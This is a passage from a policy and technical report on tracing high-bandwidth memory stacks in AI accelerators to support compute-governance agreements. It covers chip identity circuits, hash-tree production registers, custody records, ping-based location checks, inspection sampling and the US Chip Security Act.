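If an operator moves a stack from accelerator A to accelerator B, A can no longer produce its joint signature, and B reports a key that is not in its record. Under InterPUF, the stack would fail in B even without a central register, because its stored hash depends on A's interposer. But B's owner could register the stack again, so the binding has to include a signature from someone other than the owner. Inspectors would still have to check A or B to notice the move.

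A legitimate repair looks much the same. A plant may find a faulty stack during testing and replace it before shipment, though this is probably practical only before it seals the gaps with resin. If the plant has already burned the binding into fuses, it may have to scrap the whole package, so it should wait until the final test to bind the parts. For later repairs, the plant and the inspectors could jointly cancel the old record and sign a new one. If the repair switched a faulty connection to a spare, a fingerprint of the wires would also have to be measured again.

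The removed parts need as much attention as the new record. TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for its largest packages in production (Design & Reuse, *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress*, 2026). At 98 percent, a plant that started a million packages would produce 20,000 failed packages containing 160,000 stacks. Many of those stacks might still work, so inspectors would have to see them destroyed or keep them on the register.

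The hardest case is a package that an undeclared plant assembles entirely from genuine parts. The host and every stack can sign correctly, and the plant can calculate a consistent *P*, so only a declared plant's signature is missing. Inspectors would notice the missing signature as soon as they examined the package, but they would first have to find the package.

The interposer would do little to stop such a plant. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues warn in *ToSHI* that someone could take a package apart, copy its interposer and build clones with chiplets from the open market. They add that an assembler cannot overproduce complete packages without extra chiplets. The missing hosts and stacks are therefore a better clue for inspectors than the interposer. Inspectors would also have more plants to watch than a few years ago. *Tech Forum 2025* predicted that companies other than TSMC would have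 31 percent of the world's CoWoS-class capacity by the end of 2026, and named SJSemi as a supplier for China's domestic market.

### Base die or interposer

| | Base die | Interposer or bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The memory maker or its foundry | Usually the packaging company or a foundry |
| Number per accelerator | One per stack | One interposer, several bridges, or both |
| Replacement | Requires removing one stack | For an interposer, requires removing the host and every stack |
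| Transistors today | Yes | Rarely |
| Traffic within reach | Everything to and from one stack | None if passive; if active, whatever passes through its transistors |

Nvidia's Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, each with its own base die, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC expects packages with up to 24 stacks by 2029. An identity in the interposer would need only one circuit per package instead of one per base die, and replacing it would require taking the whole package apart. It would save little chip area, though, because a signing block takes up so little of a base die.

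The base die is a better site than the interposer for tracing memory. Its identity exists before packaging, so inspectors can follow a stack from the memory factory to the packaging plant, and that identity stays with the stack after it is removed from the package. An interposer's identity begins only at packaging. If someone desolders eight stacks and discards the rest of the package, inspectors can't use the interposer to find out where the stacks went.

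An active interposer could check how the parts of a package work together better than a base die could, because a base die has access only to its own stack's traffic. Active bridges like TSMC's would have less of this advantage, since each covers only one or a few connections. But they sit directly between the host and the memory, where an attacker would have to insert a relay. TSMC designed its bridge to improve signals, and SemiAnalysis mentions no security function in it. Adding a timing check to the bridge would require extra circuits, and the bridge would have to report the result through a chip that can sign it.

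## Traceability: from a known identity to a known location

An identity circuit can show inspectors which memory stack they have found. To learn whether it is in the right place, they also need a record of which factory made it, who has held it since, and who should have it now. The case for tracing the world's HBM this way rests on five premises:

1. Every stack has an identity that is hard to copy.
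2. The maker enters that identity in a register when it finishes the stack.
3. Each new holder reports the transfer to the register.
4. Inspectors can read the identities of stacks in use.
5. Somebody notices a stack that is not on the register.

If all five were true, an evader would have to build accelerators from unregistered memory and keep them all away from inspectors.

The premise about identity is the closest to being true, because stacks already report a serial number in DEVICE_ID. The main objection is that anyone can repeat that number, and no memory maker has announced a base die that can sign its own attestations. For the next few years, a register would therefore consist mostly of numbers that a state could easily fake, although a smuggler would struggle to do so.

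### Birth records for chips

The chip designer AMD already offers provenance records for its own products. According to AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters*, a customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a hardware bill of materials signed by AMD. This file lists what the device contains and where it came from, including the manufacturing lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the location of the fab. A customer who already has such a file can ask AMD to confirm that it is authentic and unaltered.

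A large chip company can evidently keep a record for each device and share it with outsiders. AMD mentions export violations and overproduction as reasons for doing so. But the record runs only from the design hand-off to the finished silicon, and an inspector mostly wants to know what happened afterwards. The signature also protects only the file, so someone who prints a genuine barcode on a fake chip will get a genuine file for it. The service starts with AMD's own silicon, and AMD plans to extend it to larger assemblies. An accelerator's bill of materials could then list its memory stacks by serial number, though AMD does not mention memory.

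Others in the industry want longer records. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), published by the chip-manufacturing trade association SEMI, summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, who wants every major step from wafer fabrication through packaging to distribution to leave a permanent record that independent auditors check. Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, goes further and proposes that each chiplet leave the factory locked and that each new owner prove its right to the part before loading firmware or keys. Samuel writes for Cadence, which sells the security circuits this would require.

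These companies want to keep counterfeits and altered parts out of their products. That gives a memory maker a reason to record its stacks, but no reason to disclose how many it makes. Output and yield figures are commercial secrets, which is the strongest objection to assuming that makers will register every stack when it is made. A maker can run an excellent provenance service for the stacks it registers while leaving others out.

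### A hash tree over the production record

In a proposal addressed to TSMC, nacicankaya suggests a way to guard such records against later tampering by insiders without publishing them. The company could publish one short hash that depends on its entire list of chip IDs. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2 nm process. Someone with that kind of access, nacicankaya argues, might also be able to erase the records of smuggled chips.

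The hash comes from a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. For a list of eight chips, it works like this:

1. TSMC hashes each of the eight entries separately.
2. It joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It does the same again, which leaves two, and once more, which leaves one. This last hash is the root, and TSMC publishes it.

If anyone changes a single digit of an entry, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash above it up to the root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips. The method is well tested. Web browsers use it to check a public log of website certificates, which has recorded over 2.5 billion since 2013, according to nacicankaya.

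The tree also allows a short proof that a particular chip is on the list. For the third chip, TSMC would give the inspector that chip's entry, the hash of the fourth entry, the hash of the first pair, and the joint hash of entries five to eight. The inspector combines them in order and checks that the result matches the published root. For a register of 50 million stacks, the proof takes 26 hashes of 32 bytes, or 832 bytes.

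Chip IDs are easy to guess, so a proof about one chip can leak a little information about another. A lot of 25 wafers with 450 dies each has only 11,250 possible IDs, so anyone who received a neighbouring chip's hash as part of a proof could try them all to find that chip's ID. Adding a secret random number to each entry prevents this. Sorting the list by ID would also let the maker prove that an ID is absent by revealing the two entries on either side of where it would appear.

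A matching root proves that the list has not changed since publication, but not that it was complete to begin with. A maker that left out 100,000 stacks would still get a valid root for the shorter list. nacicankaya considers this possibility in a footnote and finds it rather contrived, because a company would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and without anyone noticing.

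That reasoning is persuasive for chips that already exist, but much weaker for chips made after an agreement is in sight, because a maker with something to hide would leave it out from the start. A root that Samsung published this month for the HBM3E it made in 2024 would therefore deserve more trust than one it published in 2029 for that year's production. Roots take few resources to produce, so memory makers have little reason to wait.

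### Two lists that have to agree

A list's completeness is easier to check when another company has its own list of the same parts. If an outside foundry makes the HBM4 base dies, it could publish a root for its list of working dies, and the memory maker could publish a root for its list of what happened to them.

Suppose the foundry's list has 4.5 million dies, and the memory maker's list has 3.5 million finished stacks, 900,000 scrapped parts and 50,000 dies in storage. That leaves 50,000 dies unaccounted for. Counting wafers would give roughly the same total, but the lists also give the lot, wafer and position of each missing die. If one of those dies later turns up in a seized accelerator, inspectors know who had it last.

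Both companies should publish their roots before either sees the other's list. Otherwise the memory maker could wait for the foundry's list and add just enough false scrap entries to match it. After publication, a list altered this way would no longer match the maker's own root.

Packaging plants could provide a third list. Each stack that a memory maker ships should appear in exactly one plant's list of deliveries, along with the accelerator it went into. A stack that shipped but never arrived would be obvious within weeks, long before anyone inspected a data centre.

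A foundry and a memory maker could still cheat together if the foundry ran extra wafers, sold the dies to the memory maker, and both left them off their lists. Comparing the lists also shows little when one company controls both, as with Samsung's standard HBM4, or when no foundry is involved, as with Micron's. nacicankaya recommends a record from TSMC partly because neither the United States nor China controls the company. A register of memory has no similarly neutral source, because Micron is American, CXMT is Chinese, and the two largest makers are in South Korea, a US ally.

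### Following a stack from holder to holder

After packaging, the memory travels inside an accelerator. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that designers often don't sell AI chips directly to the people who use them. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had six stacks of HBM, as an Nvidia H200 does, they contained about 2.7 million stacks.

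nacicankaya points to a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the chain signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip on. A signature from the receiving company would be useful too. The seller would stay responsible for a stack until the buyer had confirmed its arrival, so a seller could not simply name an innocent company as the new holder.

The strongest objection to relying on custody records is that signatures don't stop a buyer from lying about what it will do with the goods. The smuggling network that US authorities shut down in December 2025 used shell companies and false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. A shell company can validly sign for a delivery, and the register would then show that it had accepted the chips. By the time someone visited its address, the chips could be in another country.

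The register would also contain honest mistakes. A stack might change hands five times between the memory factory and the final user. If companies record each transfer correctly 99.9 percent of the time, about 0.5 percent of stacks end up with a faulty record. In a register of 50 million, that is about 250,000 stacks, and smuggled stacks would be hard to distinguish from them. Automatic scanning would lower the error rate, and most errors would affect whole shipments, which are easier to sort out than single parts. Inspectors would still need a way to correct the register that cheats could not use to falsify it.

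### Locating stacks in use

A custody record shows where a memory stack should be. To find out where it actually is, inspectors have to rely on the accelerator that contains it, because the stack has no network connection of its own.

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways of locating AI chips: physical inspections, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and one form of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. In ping-based verification, trusted servers measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

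Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after a challenge is sent must have come from within 500 kilometres. Extra delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Timing replies therefore helps against an operator who relays challenges to a hidden site, because the detour adds time. The method works only as long as nobody has copied the chip's key, and it is too coarse to tell a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city.

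For a ping to locate the memory as well, the accelerator would have to include its stacks' signed identities in the reply. Otherwise, the ping would confirm only the processor's location, and the original memory might be elsewhere.

Companies are starting to collect this sort of data for processors. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The tool is meant for tracking GPUs, but it might also be able to collect memory serial numbers, perhaps with only a software update, since the host can read them at every start-up. However, it looks most like the inventory software that Feldgoise and colleagues judged not secure enough, because it runs on machines that the operator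 controls.

The strongest objection to the premise that inspectors can read stacks in use is that no law currently requires operators to let anyone read them.

### Sampling for unregistered stacks

Suppose 1 percent of the stacks at a declared site are not on the register. Inspectors who read 299 stacks at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unregistered stack, by the formula for sampling chips from a register.

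That calculation assumes 299 independent draws, but stacks in the same package are not independent. An undeclared accelerator probably contains eight unregistered stacks, so after reading one stack in a package, inspectors learn almost nothing from the other seven. If they read every stack in 38 accelerators, they get 304 readings but only 38 independent draws, and their chance of finding an unregistered stack is 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32 percent.

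An operator may instead have replaced single faulty stacks with unregistered ones, so that 8 percent of accelerators have exactly one unregistered stack and the rest have none. In that case, reading all eight stacks in each of 38 accelerators works very well.

The table uses a site with 10,000 accelerators in ten equal halls. In every row, 1 percent of all stacks are unregistered.

| Where the unregistered stacks are | What inspectors read | Chance of finding one |
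|---|---|---|
| Single stacks spread over 8% of accelerators | All stacks in 38 accelerators | 96% |
| All eight stacks in 1% of accelerators | All stacks in 38 accelerators | 32% |
| All eight stacks in 1% of accelerators | One stack in each of 299 accelerators | 95% |
| As above, but all in one hall | One stack in each of 299 accelerators in one hall chosen at random | 10% |

Inspectors should therefore pick 299 accelerators from across the whole site. Reading all eight stacks in each takes only microseconds longer than reading one, and it also covers cases where a single stack was replaced. The last row matters because undeclared machines will often arrive in one shipment and go into one room, and an operator may prefer to show inspectors a different room.

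The figure of 299 also assumes that reading an unregistered stack always reveals it as unregistered. With plain serial numbers, the host can return a registered number instead. If a reading exposes only one unregistered stack in ten, inspectors need about 2,995 draws, and against a careful state the proportion exposed could be close to zero. Signatures would bring that proportion close to one, unless the cheat has stolen keys or can relay the messages.

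Errors in the register cause false alarms. If one stack in a thousand at an honest site has a faulty record, a sample of 299 stacks will include at least one faulty record about 26 percent of the time. If every mismatch counted as a violation under an agreement, about a quarter of honest sites would be accused at each inspection. A mismatch should instead lead to a closer look at that accelerator and its neighbours.

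Physical visits are expensive as well. Tavenner reports that the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise calls inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicion. The simulations concerned export enforcement, where a missed chip is one harm to be weighed against others. Rival states checking a treaty may well pay more for the assurance of a visit.

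### Diversion, undeclared production and the hard cases

Identity helps mainly with diversion, because a diverted stack is on the register and its absence can be noticed even if inspectors never find it. If the register lists 50 million stacks and inspectors and hosts account for 49 million, the missing million could equip 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The register gives a serial number and last known holder for each missing stack. If a secret factory had made another million stacks, the number missing from the register would still be one million, because the factory's stacks were never registered.

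| Case | Type of evasion | Entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E and older stock | Diversion if makers supply their old sales records; otherwise it resembles undeclared production | Only if someone adds it later |
| Stack removed from another package | Diversion | Yes, under its old accelerator |
| Good stack that its maker reports as scrap | Undeclared production | Only as a scrapped base die, if at all |
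| Good accelerator that its operator reports as scrap | Diversion | Yes, as destroyed |
| Stack from a maker outside the agreement | Undeclared production | No |
| Stack at a hidden site | Either | Depends on where the memory came from |

**Older stock** would be the largest problem at the start of an agreement. HBM3E and earlier stacks, including those that Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled from Samsung, left the factory before any register existed. States could declare their stock by a set date, but a state that wanted a hidden reserve would declare less than it had. Samsung's sales records are a better starting point. If they link serial numbers to customers, inspectors could register those stacks under their first buyer and ask the buyer what became of them. A commitment to those records now would prevent later disputes over whether someone had edited them. The stacks would still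 have no signing keys, so a stack found in the right place with the right serial number might be a copy.

Identity helps most with **recovered stacks**, because the register still places them in the old accelerator and inspectors can detect the move by reading the new machine once. An evader will try to put that machine where nobody reads it. Inspectors can respond by checking the old accelerator, and accept it as scrapped only when its owner hands over the remains with all the memory attached.

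Scrap at the memory factory is a similar but harder problem, because a failed stack may never have received a serial number. But if the foundry has given every base die an ID, even a failed stack is on a list. Inspectors can pick entries from the scrap list and ask to see the parts. If a tenth of the supposed scrap has really gone into hidden accelerators, 29 requests give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one part that the maker cannot show. The maker could substitute failed stacks from elsewhere, so inspectors would have to check the ID of each base die and not just count the parts. They would also have to test whether each part had really failed.

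**A maker outside the agreement** would not have to register its memory. CXMT would be in this position if China did not join. Its stacks would stand out at a declared site, because inspectors could treat any memory without a valid identity as contraband, but no inspector would be there to check at an undeclared site. If China did join, CXMT would have to register its production, and people would have to watch the factory to confirm that it had registered everything.

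Sampling cannot find **a hidden site**, however large the sample, because inspectors can only draw from the stacks they can reach. The formula gives the chance of finding an unregistered stack among those stacks only. If the site uses diverted memory, inspectors can at least infer from the gap in the register that such a site may exist and roughly how large it could be. If the memory came from undeclared production, they have to rely on other evidence, such as electricity use or information from an employee.

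### Who would register and read the numbers

The technology itself doesn't force companies to use it, and they have reasons not to. Using it would reveal a memory maker's output and a reseller's customers, and would expose an operator to awkward questions about every repair. Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would provide serial numbers "where available", so a state could withhold them by claiming they are unavailable.

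The most effective rule would probably apply to packaging plants, which handle the stacks while they are still loose and already test the memory. The rule could forbid plants to mount unregistered stacks and require them to report which stacks went into which accelerator. Memory makers would then have to register their products to sell them. A plant that broke the rule could be cut off from further memory supplies, which would stop its AI business within weeks. This would not deter a plant that only wanted to build secret accelerators from secret memory.

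Operators could be required to submit the list of stacks at every start-up and after every repair, and to explain any missing answers by a deadline. Rewards may work better than penalties for some operators. For example, a country that agreed to readings could get faster export approvals.

Rewards for informants could help expose production missing from the register, for example by encouraging an engineer at a secret memory line to report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who provide credible information about illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). However, the House has not yet passed the bill, which covers breaches of US export controls but not of a treaty.

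### US law on tracking chips

As of 5 December 2026, no US law requires anyone to track AI chips after export, but Congress is close to passing one. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the effort had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

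The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

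Supporters now want to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills, and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the odds of passage look good.

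The final wording may differ from earlier drafts. The most recent detailed draft is Huizenga's (2026) amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent abroad. This could be a periodic audit, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, a ping-based location check, or another method Commerce finds convincing. The department could also keep a record of every covered product's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making or selling the product.

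That record would be the closest thing in US law to the register an agreement needs, but it is optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training but is right that the record is optional, since both the March text and Huizenga's June amendment give Commerce the power without requiring Commerce to use it. Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which gives an operator time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Knowing the date would also undermine the sampling calculation, because the operator could prepare for the 299 draws.

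The bill appears to cover loose HBM stacks. It applies to products in export category 3A090 and some related ones, if they are for data centres, and the Commerce Department added HBM to that category in December 2024, as item 3A090.c. Once a stack is inside an accelerator, the export rules classify the package by its processor, so the law would apply to the accelerator rather than the stack. Huizenga's bill does not require anyone to record which stacks an accelerator contains.

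Even for loose stacks, the effect would probably be small. A bare stack cannot respond to a location ping, so Commerce would have to rely on audits or company statements. Most stacks go from South Korean factories to packaging plants in Asia, and it is unclear how many of those shipments US export law covers. The amendment would not oblige Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it could not be used to require a signing circuit in the base die. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC, from the security requirements, though Commerce could still ask them for information. It also imposes nothing on chips inside the United States, even though an agreement would have to count some of the world's largest clusters there.

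Congress has also become more cautious about what chips should do. The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's 2026 text drops both and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch. Commerce would still review possible improvements, including practices for tracing parts over a product's life. It would have two years for the first review and up to two more to act on it, so a requirement covering the memory stack might not apply until the end of 2030.
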